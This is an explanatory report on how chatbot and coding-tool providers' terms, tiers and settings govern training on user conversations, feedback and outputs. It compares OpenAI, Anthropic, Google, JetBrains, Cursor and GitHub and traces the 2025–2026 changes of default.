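# How AI providers' rights over user conversations shape training data and model behavior

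## How a conversation with a chatbot becomes training data

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A model learns to do this through training, in which computers adjust its weights, a very large set of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a large body of examples. Some of those examples come from people who use the chatbots. The provider, the company that runs the chatbot and writes its terms of service, usually keeps a copy of each conversation, and the terms determine whether it may train later models on that copy.

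Whether a provider may train on a conversation depends mostly on the user's tier, or class of account: free, paid individual, business, enterprise, or API (the interface that developers' software uses to call a model directly). Consumer tiers mostly have an opt-out default, which allows training unless the user switches it off. Business tiers mostly have an opt-in default, under which the customer must switch training on. A conversation is training-eligible if the terms and settings allow the provider to train on it, whether or not the provider ever does.

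### From the send button to the dataset

Dana, an invented user with a free account, pastes a letter from her former landlord into a chatbot and asks it to draft a reply demanding her deposit back. The letter contains both their names, an address and a bank account number. The first draft gives May as the month her tenancy ended. Dana writes "The letter says March", gets a corrected draft, presses the thumbs-up button and copies the text into an email. Her messages, including the pasted letter, are prompts, and the two drafts are outputs. The thumbs-up is feedback, an explicit judgment. Her correction and her copying are implicit signals, which a provider can interpret as judgments although she did not offer them as such. Together these make up the interaction data.

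OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe what happens next in scattered help pages and seldom give the order of the steps, so the sequence here is partly a reconstruction. The companies first store the conversation. OpenAI's help page on its consumer services lists prompts, responses, images and files among the content the company may use to improve its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists the entire chat and the user's style settings, but excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies their text into the chat. Dana's letter is included because she pasted it into the chat.

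The provider then checks the account's tier and training setting. Dana has a consumer account and has never changed the training setting, so her conversation passes. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, states that the company excludes data from its business products and the API by default. The same letter in an employer's ChatGPT Enterprise account would be excluded unless the employer had chosen to share data.

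Temporary chats in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (where Anthropic calls them incognito chats) also stay out of training data, though a ChatGPT user who saves one turns it into an ordinary chat. Deletion is less reliable. OpenAI erases a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If Dana deletes her conversation after OpenAI has de-identified it, a copy can survive. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity in the meantime.

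De-identification means removing names, contact details and account links from data before use. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes an automatic step that separates chats from the user's ID, and OpenAI (2025) describes a similar one for ChatGPT. Finding personal details inside the text is harder. OpenAI has released a tool for this, Privacy Filter, and uses a version of it internally. It is a small language model that reads a text in one pass and labels personal details in eight categories, including private names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. Software can then replace each labeled passage with a placeholder. On a public benchmark, the tool found about 98% of the personal details, and about 94% of what it flagged was correct. OpenAI warns that it is not an anonymization tool and can miss uncommon identifiers. In Dana's letter,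 it would probably catch the names and the bank account but might well miss a remark that the landlord runs the only bakery in a certain village.

What remains is still far more than anyone can read, and some of it is repetitive, so developers sample and filter. For example, *WildChat* (2024) published about a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT through the researchers' own web page and agreed to the collection and release of their chats. Another team's paper, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), took 478,498 English conversations from this collection and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336. This step cut about a fifth of the conversations for reasons unrelated to consent or privacy. The team then split the rest by user, so that no one's chats appeared in both the training and test portions, and divided the 343,951 training conversations into 1,047,930 examples, about three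 from each.

If Dana's chat is sampled, a person may read it. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, judge whether Gemini's answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors read conversations to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. After that, the conversation, or a piece of it, enters a dataset. Outsiders rarely see this last step, but *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported one confirmed case in which OpenAI's training and testing systems held images that people had put into ChatGPT. Their data was eligible because they had not opted out.

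### What each use takes from the conversation

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Anthropic lists user conversations among its sources of training data and allows itself to use that data at any stage of training, including pre-training. Further pre-training on chats would use Dana's transcript as plain text, including both the wrong draft and the right one. Her thumbs-up would have no effect, because next-word prediction does not depend on whether an answer was good.

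In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of a prompt and an answer worth imitating. Dana's request and the corrected draft could form one such pair, and the thumbs-up would help the developer find it. A reviewer's rewrite can also replace the model's answer.

To create preference data, people judge which of several answers to the same prompt is best. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a number, called the reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces many answers, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses feedback in this process from its employees, hired trainers, red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) and users whose settings allow it. Dana contributes a realistic prompt, for which the developer can generate and compare new answers,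 and a single binary judgment. Nobody can tell from that judgment whether she liked the tone, the legal argument or only the corrected date.

A developer can also take the reward signal directly from live use, raising the reward when people keep a draft and lowering it when they rephrase the question. Dana's copying of the text would then count toward the score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a related method that needs neither ratings nor a reward model. It splits conversations into triples: the history so far, the model's response, and the user's next message. Models often revise an answer well after reading the user's next message, so the method trains the model, without showing it that message, toward the response it would have favored after reading it. "The letter says March" would push the model toward reading the letter properly the first time. The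 method's weakness is that it relies on the user's feedback, and the triple would have looked much the same if Dana had insisted on a wrong date.

Safety classifiers are separate models that detect harmful or rule-breaking content, and training them requires labeled transcripts. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the company may still use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve its internal safety models, even if the user has opted out of training.

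Evaluating a model on conversations does not change its weights. *WildChat* sets aside 14,743 conversations for a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. OpenAI uses the API data that organizations choose to share both to measure model quality and to inform training. Such a test may use only Dana's prompt, but it can still affect what users get, because developers look at test results when they decide which version of a model to release.

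When users rate a chatbot's response, they often share the conversation with the provider too. When a Claude user presses thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. If a Gemini user has turned off activity saving and then submits feedback, Google also receives her chats from the last 24 hours.

### Owning, licensing and processing

If OpenAI's chatbot drafts a letter for Dana, the letter belongs to her under the company's *Terms of Use* (2026). She keeps her rights in the input, the contract's word for prompts, and OpenAI assigns her whatever rights it has in the output. The same terms let OpenAI use both to develop and improve its services, though she can opt out of training. These provisions are compatible because ownership is the general right to control a thing, while a license is permission for somebody else to use it in certain ways. A photographer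 who lets a newspaper print a picture still owns the picture. OpenAI does not call its permission a license, but it works as one. OpenAI has wider permission to use feedback, which it may use "without restriction or compensation".

OpenAI gives its business customers the same ownership in nearly the same words, but by default it does not train on their content, so ownership does not determine whether OpenAI trains on a conversation. The ownership terms also bind only OpenAI and its customer. Dana's landlord wrote the letter she pasted and probably holds the copyright in it. OpenAI's terms address this by having Dana promise that she has the rights to submit it.

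Data protection law governs whether a company may handle information about an identifiable person, regardless of who owns the text. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "processing" covers nearly anything a company does with such information, including storing it, and requires a legal basis. For Gemini, Google relies on its contract with the user when it answers a prompt, on consent when it uses audio recordings to improve its services, and on "legitimate interests" when it uses chats to improve its models. Legitimate interests don't require consent, but a company can't rely on them if the person's interests outweigh its own. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI also claims legitimate interests as its basis for using personal information in its training data. Where this law applies, the landlord has rights over what the letter reveals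 about him, including a right to object, even though he never accepted anybody's terms. OpenAI explains how it handles personal information in a privacy policy that isn't part of its terms, so someone who read only the contract would miss most of this.

### Why providers want conversations

Besides user conversations, OpenAI lists public web text, data from partner companies and the work of human trainers as sources of training data, and it increasingly uses its own models to generate synthetic examples. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) argue that public web text is running short because developers have already harvested what is accessible. They say that good human writing has become scarce, so companies are turning to the private data they hold and quietly changing their terms so they can use it.

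Scarcity of other data is probably only part of the reason providers train on conversations. A web page seldom shows a person asking for help, getting a wrong answer and saying so. A paid annotator can write such an exchange, but the need is made up and the annotator never has to use the answer. Synthetic requests reflect what a model has already learned about what people ask. Providers receive huge numbers of real conversations without commissioning them, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* treats the users' reactions in them as material a model can keep learning from after release.

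OpenAI tells users that their content makes its models more accurate and better at solving their specific problems. It gives no figure for the improvement, and it has an obvious interest in users leaving on the setting that allows training on their conversations. The growth of synthetic data may also mean that developers need fewer real conversations than they once did.

### Why an opt-out works only forward

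Suppose Dana finds the switch in April and turns it off. OpenAI promises to keep "new conversations" out of training. Anthropic makes the same promise and also stops using previously stored chats in future training runs. Neither promise applies to finished models, and Anthropic states that the data stays in models it has already trained and in training that has already started. If a run began in March with Dana's letter in it, the model that comes out in the summer will have learned from the letter.

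According to OpenAI, a model keeps no copies of its training examples, and each example only shifts the weights slightly. Dana's letter would have changed weights that a vast amount of other text also changed, so the model has no separate entry for it that could be deleted. The sure way to remove its influence would be to retrain the model without it. The providers' account is slightly oversimplified, because both companies also describe measures to keep models from reproducing training data, which they would hardly need if models never did so. But even when a model can reproduce a passage, removing the passage from the model is no easier.

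De-identification helps protect users' privacy but makes withdrawing their data even harder. Anthropic does not link personal data that it collects incidentally in its training material to specific individuals, and says this limits its ability to find a person's information when that person asks. The date of the opt-out also matters because Anthropic may reuse the same material for newer models, so if a user waits a year to opt out, several models may already have been trained on their conversations.

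A provider's terms and a user's settings determine whether a conversation is eligible for training. The provider then selects some of the eligible conversations. If these differ systematically from the rest, which statisticians call a selection effect, the model learns from an unrepresentative sample. Training on them changes the model's weights, which may or may not change its behavior. Evidence about one of these steps is weak evidence about the next. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of developers' privacy policies, assumes that companies that say they "may" train on chats are doing so unless they explicitly rule it out. That assumption is prudent for someone deciding what to type, but a policy that permits training does not prove that it happens. OpenAI confirms the practice for ChatGPT in general, saying that the chatbot improves through further training on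 people's conversations, but does not say how much of any later model's behavior comes from them.

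## What the terms say about prompts, outputs and feedback in each tier

A user who wants to know whether a chatbot company may train on her chats will rarely find the whole answer in its privacy policy. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University collected the policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They started with each company's main policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links, then opened a new account with each chatbot and gathered any further policies that appeared during sign-up and in the settings. They found 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages.

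The team then labeled passages in the documents so that they could compare companies. Most of the labels came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which the team considers the most comprehensive privacy law in the United States. The law lets Californians see, correct and delete the personal information a company holds about them, and it requires companies to publish a full account of what they collect, but it does not prohibit the collection. The team added labels for matters that existing privacy laws don't address, such as the use of chats as training data. One member labeled each document and another checked the result. They did this by hand because they did not trust language models to do it accurately.

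In nearly every case, the team found practices in a secondary page that were missing from the main policy. Companies usually email their customers about a substantial change to the main policy, but not about a change to a secondary page. The problem persists in 2026. OpenAI publishes its notice on training under the same title in its help center and on its main website. In the help center, OpenAI warns that rating an answer can make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. The main website's copy, dated March 13, 2026, lacks this warning, so someone who read only that copy would reasonably conclude that opting out keeps their conversations out of training.

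### Six developers in May 2025

By the team's reading, all six companies train on consumer chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Amazon's privacy policies don't mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company may keep and review users' interactions to improve its AI models. Anthropic is in the group only because it changed its default in the fall of 2025, after the team had collected the policies. OpenAI and Microsoft offered a way to opt out, and Meta offered no clear one. The article is inconsistent about Google, which the text groups with Meta but the summary table lists as offering an opt-out.

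The defaults cover more than typed messages. Amazon, Google and OpenAI said they may train on files that users upload, while Microsoft excluded their contents. Microsoft also used data from its search engine, Bing, and from people's interactions with ads. Meta used posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not private messages.

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta gave itself the most discretion. It sets no fixed deletion date and keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or other people's interests.

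According to the team, four of the six companies appear to train on minors' chats. Google did so for users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI admitted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for minors, so the team inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats too. Microsoft said it did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic accepted only adults, though it did not check anyone's age at sign-up.

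Any study of this kind is weakest where it infers a company's practices from what its documents leave out, and those inferences can be wrong in either direction. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them, but the team notes that others may have done the same without mentioning it in these documents. A company's practice can also be worse than its policy suggests. The team cites a *Business Insider* investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users. Reading the policies would not have revealed this. A policy also doesn't show how many conversations a company trains on, or at what stage of training.

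The table below compares the terms for individual accounts. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic give the terms in force in late 2026. The other rows come from the Stanford team's analysis and give the terms as of May 2025, any of which may have changed since. The team's sample did not include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

| Company | Date | Default for free and paid individual accounts | Opt-out | How long the company keeps chats | Exceptions by age or region |
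|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late 2026 | Training on | Account setting or privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Parents control the setting on linked teen accounts; separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
| Anthropic | Late 2026 | Training on | Privacy settings | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Additional health-data policy in some US states |
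| Google | May 2025 | Training on | Unclear | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses | Ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in |
| Microsoft | May 2025 | Training on | Yes | For a limited time | No training on signed-in users under 18 |
| Meta | May 2025 | Training on | No clear route | Indefinitely | None stated |
| Amazon | May 2025 | Training on, judging by a notice in the chatbot | None stated | Indefinitely | None stated |

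For business accounts, the team found the usual exclusion from training, which OpenAI and Anthropic still apply by default in late 2026.

### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI may train on conversations from people who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, as it may for people on the free plan, until they turn off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone". The default is different only for organizations. King's team describes a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it, which is not quite right for OpenAI. King's team also objected to the setting's name because it makes opting out seem slightly selfish.

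According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting applies to a signed-in user's whole account, on the web and on phones. For someone who hasn't signed in, it applies only in the browser where they changed it, so a second browser would presumably start from the default. Voice mode has its own control. Archiving a chat or switching off memory, the feature that personalizes answers using details from earlier chats, makes no difference. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, a consumer guide from August 2026, says that while the setting is on, OpenAI may also train on information from services an individual has connected to ChatGPT, such as Gmail.

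OpenAI's own page now describes a second way for a complete chat to reach training with the setting off, besides ratings, which Notebookcheck names as the only documented way. The company runs "Trusted Access" programs for people whose work is more sensitive, including one named Daybreak. OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account to improve its models, whatever the user has chosen, and says the purpose is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's setting still applies outside those sessions. This exception will affect few people, but they are likely to be security specialists working with unusually sensitive material.

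Temporary chats are not used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. They create no new memories, but they can draw on existing memories about the user if the user chooses at the start to personalize the chat.

When a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, the parent decides whether OpenAI may train on the teenager's conversations. The parent cannot read those conversations, and the teenager can change the setting only by unlinking the accounts, which notifies the parent. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the default as on, while an earlier version of the page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as off. Neither version is dated or mentions a change, so a parent who linked accounts under the earlier page and hasn't checked since could easily be wrong about the current default. The newer page also confirms, for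 linked accounts at least, what King's team had only inferred about OpenAI and minors. When a linked teenager turns 18, the parental controls end but the other settings stay the same.

Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and running code, has a separate training control. The ordinary opt-out covers the tasks a user gives it. "Include environments", in the Codex settings, determines whether OpenAI may also train on additional context from the environment, the working setup in which the agent runs. Neither the ChatGPT setting nor OpenAI's privacy portal changes this control. The environment could expose much more data than the prompt, since it can contain a whole project while the prompt contains one sentence about a bug.

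In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree. This covers ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, as well as the API. Individual users' protection depends on a setting and on consumer terms that OpenAI can change. It must give 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them.

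A person can also move from consumer to business terms without choosing to. If someone opens a personal account with a work email address, OpenAI may add that account to the employer's business account after giving notice. The business default on training would then presumably apply to new chats, which many people would welcome, but the employer's administrator could also open the account and read its contents. For someone who has been asking a chatbot about a medical problem or a new job, this access could matter much more than whether the chats are used for training.

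### Free tokens for shared data

According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, API customers can give up their exclusion from training, and OpenAI rewards some of them for doing so. Sharing is off until an owner of the customer's organization turns it on for all or selected projects. Enterprise customers cannot share ordinary inputs and outputs, and customers who have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data cannot share anything.

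What an organization receives in return depends on what it shares. Customers who share their evaluations, the tests they use to compare models, can run up to seven a week for free. Those who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a customer adapts an OpenAI model with its own reward signal, pay a lower price to use the resulting model. Qualifying organizations that share ordinary inputs and outputs receive free tokens, the units of text by which OpenAI charges.

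The allowance is up to one million tokens a day across a group of larger models and up to ten million across a group of smaller ones. Customers at OpenAI's two lowest usage levels get a quarter of those amounts. If a request would push the day's total over the limit, OpenAI charges for the whole request. In the company's example, a customer who has used 975,000 free tokens sends a request of 30,000 and pays for all 30,000. OpenAI can end the program with 30 days' notice.

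OpenAI's consumer terms offer individuals nothing comparable. The program is good evidence that OpenAI wants real API traffic, since it gives up revenue to get it. It doesn't show how much of that traffic is used to train models, because OpenAI also uses the shared data for other purposes, such as finding usage patterns and designing evaluations.

The arrangement leaves out the people who use the customer's software. Suppose Dana, the invented tenant who wanted her deposit back, had taken her letter to an advice app built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI would not train on it by default, but the app's owner could turn sharing on, perhaps to get the free tokens, and Dana would have no OpenAI setting to refuse it. OpenAI has the customer confirm that it has the necessary permissions. Dana would learn of the sharing only if the app's privacy notice disclosed it and she read the notice.

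### One rating, a whole conversation

Now suppose Dana uses ChatGPT directly and has turned training off. At the end of a long exchange about her landlord, she presses thumbs up under a helpful answer. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, including the letter she pasted at the beginning with the bank account number in it. Training stays off for everything else. A thumbs-down would give OpenAI the same permission.

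A provider can learn little from a thumbs-down without seeing the question and the answer, and the fault often lies several messages earlier, so it makes sense to collect some of the conversation with the rating. It is harder to see why the ChatGPT clause must cover the entire conversation, with no cutoff at the point where the user gave feedback. OpenAI has a narrower arrangement for its API customers. In the Playground, a web page where developers try out models, the thumbs-down button appears only if an organization owner has enabled it, and clicking it gives the person the option of sharing the conversation up to that point.

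OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allows the company to use feedback to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services, while the American terms allow it to use feedback without restriction. The difference probably matters little for training, since training a model is an obvious way to improve a service.

Anthropic has a similar exception. Under its earlier consumer terms, it generally did not train on private chats, but it made exceptions for feedback and for material flagged by its safety systems. Both exceptions survived the 2025 change. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a note for Open Terms Archive, which records changes in online contracts, points out that they apply even to users who opt out. According to ConductAtlas, another service that tracks such documents, Anthropic's terms state that it "will" use the material for training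 in these two cases, while OpenAI writes that it "may". The difference may be slight in practice, because a company that says it will use such material can still discard most of it when assembling a dataset.

At Anthropic, rating an answer also affects how long the company can keep the conversation. According to the Stanford team, a user who has opted out can expect Anthropic to keep her chats for 30 days. If she rates one answer, Anthropic can keep the whole conversation for up to five years instead of 30 days.

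The exception also applies to Anthropic's business customers. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* says that the company may train on chats and coding sessions if someone sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise chooses to allow it. An employee who rates an answer might therefore release a conversation that her employer assumed its contract protected. At OpenAI, by contrast, API users cannot send such feedback until an owner of their organization allows it.

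All of these clauses concern ratings that people give on purpose. The contracts are much less informative about implicit signals, such as copying an answer or giving up on a chat. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, lists the features people use and the actions they take as "usage data", which OpenAI may use to improve and develop its services. The policy's opt-out applies to "content", its word for what users type and upload. OpenAI does not state there that it trains models on usage data, but users who opt out have no explicit assurance that it doesn't. A record of which answers people copied would be useful for training even without the text of their prompts.

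### License type in coding tools

JetBrains, which makes programming tools such as IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, is more exact about implicit signals. Its *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice*, last updated on July 7, 2026, distinguishes behavioral data from what the company calls detailed code-related data. Behavioral data contains no code. JetBrains may use it to train small models that control product features, such as when a feature activates, but not models that write code or text. Detailed data contains the full prompt the program sends to a language model, the full reply, source code, edit history and the commands a programmer runs. JetBrains may train AI models on it and keeps it for one year.

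Whether JetBrains collects the detailed data depends on the license:

| JetBrains license | Collection of detailed code-related data |
|---|---|
| Individual, non-commercial | On by default; the user can opt out |
| Individual, commercial; trials and early-access versions | Only with the user's explicit consent |
| Free licenses for students, classrooms and open-source projects | Only with the user's explicit consent |
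| Free Community versions of IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm | Off, with no way to turn it on |
| Organization | Off unless an administrator allows it, and then only with each user's consent |
| Organization with a data-sharing contract | On for everyone; individuals cannot change it |

Free JetBrains licenses can therefore have opposite defaults. JetBrains collects detailed data from a hobbyist with a non-commercial license unless she objects, but from a student with a classroom license only if she agrees. For the hobbyist, JetBrains relies on its legitimate interests, the same legal basis that OpenAI and Google claim for training on chats. That is hard to reconcile with the opening of the notice, where JetBrains promises to request such data through opt-in mechanisms. Employees whose company has signed a data-sharing contract have the least say, because the company has decided for them.

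Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, has a single setting, Privacy Mode, that governs training on customers' code. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that when the setting is on, neither Cursor nor the companies whose models it uses will train on the customer's code. Teams have it on by default, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off. Individuals get instructions for turning it on. The page makes this promise only for people who have Privacy Mode on, and it doesn't explain what Cursor does with the code of those who leave it off.

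A tool like Cursor also puts a second company between the user and the model. Cursor sends prompts and the surrounding code to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under agreements that they retain none of it. If customers connect Cursor to a provider with their own API key, that provider's policy applies instead, so for someone with an OpenAI key, the API's default exclusion would apply. Some models are available only if their provider retains data, and Cursor keeps these off until an administrator approves them.

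Even one company's privacy setting may not cover all its products. On its page, Cursor responds to a question about whether Privacy Mode prevents xAI from training on a user's data from Grok Bot, an agent that works on a computer in the cloud. Cursor says that Privacy Mode protects code in the editor and that Grok Bot is a separate product with its own data flows, and it refers the reader to two other pages. When Grok 4.5 is used inside the editor, the same protection applies as with any other model. A user would have to distinguish Grok 4.5 from Grok Bot to know which rule applied to her code.

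### Owning an answer without being free to train on it

Providers also limit what users may do with outputs. Users own what ChatGPT writes for them, but OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. OpenAI's business agreement and *Education terms* also contain this ban. Dana may send, sell or publish the letter ChatGPT drafted for her, but she may not use it to train a rival chatbot. OpenAI may train its own models on the letter unless she opts out.

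The ban has exceptions. An undated and apparently older version of OpenAI's business terms let customers use outputs to train models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute those models or sell access to them. For example, a company could have ChatGPT label ten thousand support emails, then use them to train an in-house program to sort the rest. Customers could also use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. The May 2025 agreement still allows "permitted exceptions".

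OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, also exclude the spoken output of ChatGPT's voice conversations from the ownership rights that users receive. People may use those recordings only for non-commercial purposes and may not distribute them as separate audio files.

It is doubtful that a provider could enforce the ban on competing models in court, as Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). A license normally works because a copyright owner can forbid copying and then permit it on conditions. But American law gives copyright only to works with a human author, so most model outputs probably have none, and OpenAI assigns any rights it might have in them to the user. The provider would then have to rely on contract law. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright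 claims, and a court might decide that this includes claims under a contract restricting the copying of uncopyrightable text. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than rules against harmful uses. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although people violated them openly.

OpenAI's contracts suggest how a provider would answer. The customer accepted the ban on competing models in exchange for access to the service, and such a promise can be binding even if the other side owns nothing. Under the May 2025 business agreement, neither party can generally recover indirect losses such as lost profits from the other, but there is an exception for customers who break the agreement's restrictions, including this ban. OpenAI can also close the account without going to court. For a company whose product runs on OpenAI's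 API, losing access could hurt more than a lawsuit that might take years.

The contract argument applies only to people who have accepted the terms. Users can post their ChatGPT answers online, and a developer who collects them from public web pages may never have had an OpenAI account. If the answers also have no copyright, OpenAI would have little basis for suing that developer.

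## Two changes of default: Claude in 2025 and GitHub Copilot in 2026

Until the fall of 2025, Anthropic, unlike the other large American chatbot companies, did not train on consumer chats unless the user had agreed or one of a few exceptions applied. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, had built the first models for its coding assistant, Copilot, from public data and hand-written code samples. Within eight months, both companies had changed their terms to let them train on what individual users typed. Both companies' old and new rules are on record, so readers can see what changed for a user who did nothing.

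### Claude's new terms

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* quotes Anthropic's earlier privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on a consumer's chats only if the person had "explicitly opted in". The exceptions were chats that had been rated or flagged for safety.

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on August 28, 2025, Anthropic asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats. The decision also covered sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when used through one of those plans. Anthropic exempted its products for companies, governments and schools, as well as its API, including API access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Claude Code therefore had opposite training defaults for personal and commercial accounts.

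Existing users at first had until September 28 to decide. Anthropic later moved the deadline to October 8, according to its running log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which lists the move as a minor update and gives no reason. Accounts differ on when the new terms took effect. Wheeler gives September 25, while the law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives August 28. The August date is partly right, because the terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted them that day. Everyone else could wait until the deadline, so the terms had no single starting date.

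The new rule applied only to new or resumed chats, so a conversation from 2024 that the user never resumed stayed out of training. If the user added a message to it after accepting, the conversation became eligible, presumably including the messages from 2024, since Anthropic allows itself to use "the entire related conversation". This is the only way the change could affect what people had written under the old promise. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* warns that merely opening an old chat is enough, but Anthropic's word is "resumed", which more naturally means continuing the conversation.

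Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company erases deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days.

A user who allows training also lets Anthropic keep her undeleted chats for five years instead of 30 days. She can't allow training but refuse the longer storage, except by deleting chats one at a time or using incognito mode. Tom's Guide wrongly reported that Anthropic keeps chats for five years either way, which would have removed one of the main reasons to opt out.

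heise online's *Opt-out required* reports that Anthropic justified the longer retention period by the time it takes to build a model. Models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and the company expected that keeping data consistent for longer would make its models more stable and predictable. This is a good reason to keep data for more than 30 days, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needs five years, which is long enough for two full development cycles and part of a third. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic wants to be free to reuse old conversations for newer models.

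The five-year retention period may have been a reduction for ratings. In July 2024, Anthropic said it kept feedback and the data that came with it for ten years.

The 2025 rule was still in force in late 2026. Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy again on July 8, 2026, adding details about connected apps, age and identity checks, and participants in its research, but it kept the training choice.

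### Whether the pop-up offered a choice

Existing users saw the new terms in a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a guide from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already on. Users could postpone the decision by pressing "Not now", but after October 8 they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The switch was also on by default when new users signed up. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training and to five years of storage.

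Anthropic described the change in its announcement as "giving users the choice", and its help pages still say that it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us". King's team calls the same arrangement opt-out by default. Goldfarb likewise told its clients that Anthropic could use their data unless they actively opted out. BGR's consumer guide, *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*, instead told readers that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically.

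BGR is right that Anthropic didn't change anyone's account without an answer. Interrupting users to ask them gave them a much better chance of noticing than switching training on for everyone and announcing it in a blog post would have. But the screen had an answer already selected, and a person in a hurry would accept it without considering it.

Anthropic's consumer contract allows training by default. The terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, permit it "unless you opt out of training through your account settings", and the privacy policy has nearly the same wording. Anthropic's help pages describe the same setting as something the user allows, but the contract is what binds the two sides. According to Wheeler, the revised policy also cites a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI benefits society, which would not require consent.

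King's team objects to such defaults because most people leave settings as they find them, especially settings whose effects they cannot see. We cannot tell from the terms how many Claude users left this switch alone. The team wants lawmakers to require an opt-in default. Anthropic could have met that demand with a pop-up that had the switch turned off, or with two equally prominent buttons and neither selected. The two buttons would also have fitted Anthropic's description of a choice better than the screen it used.

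Some of the criticism went too far. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, a summary of the King study, calls the revision "a quiet change", although Anthropic emailed its users about it and then made them answer a pop-up. The terms "opt-in" and "opt-out" are also easy to confuse. In a footnote, King's team describes Anthropic as moving from opt-out to opt-in, the reverse of what the article explains elsewhere.

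### What GitHub may collect from Copilot

Copilot suggests code while a programmer types and answers questions in a chat window. On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. The data includes:

- prompts, and the code that Copilot shows to the model with them;
- suggestions that the user accepted or modified;
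- the code around the cursor, and the comments and documentation the user writes;
- file names, the structure of the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), and how the user moves around in it;
- use of features such as chat and inline suggestions, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

GitHub describes implicit signals in much more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic does. A programmer who accepts a suggestion and then rewrites half of it shows GitHub which half was wrong, and GitHub openly lists such edits as training material.

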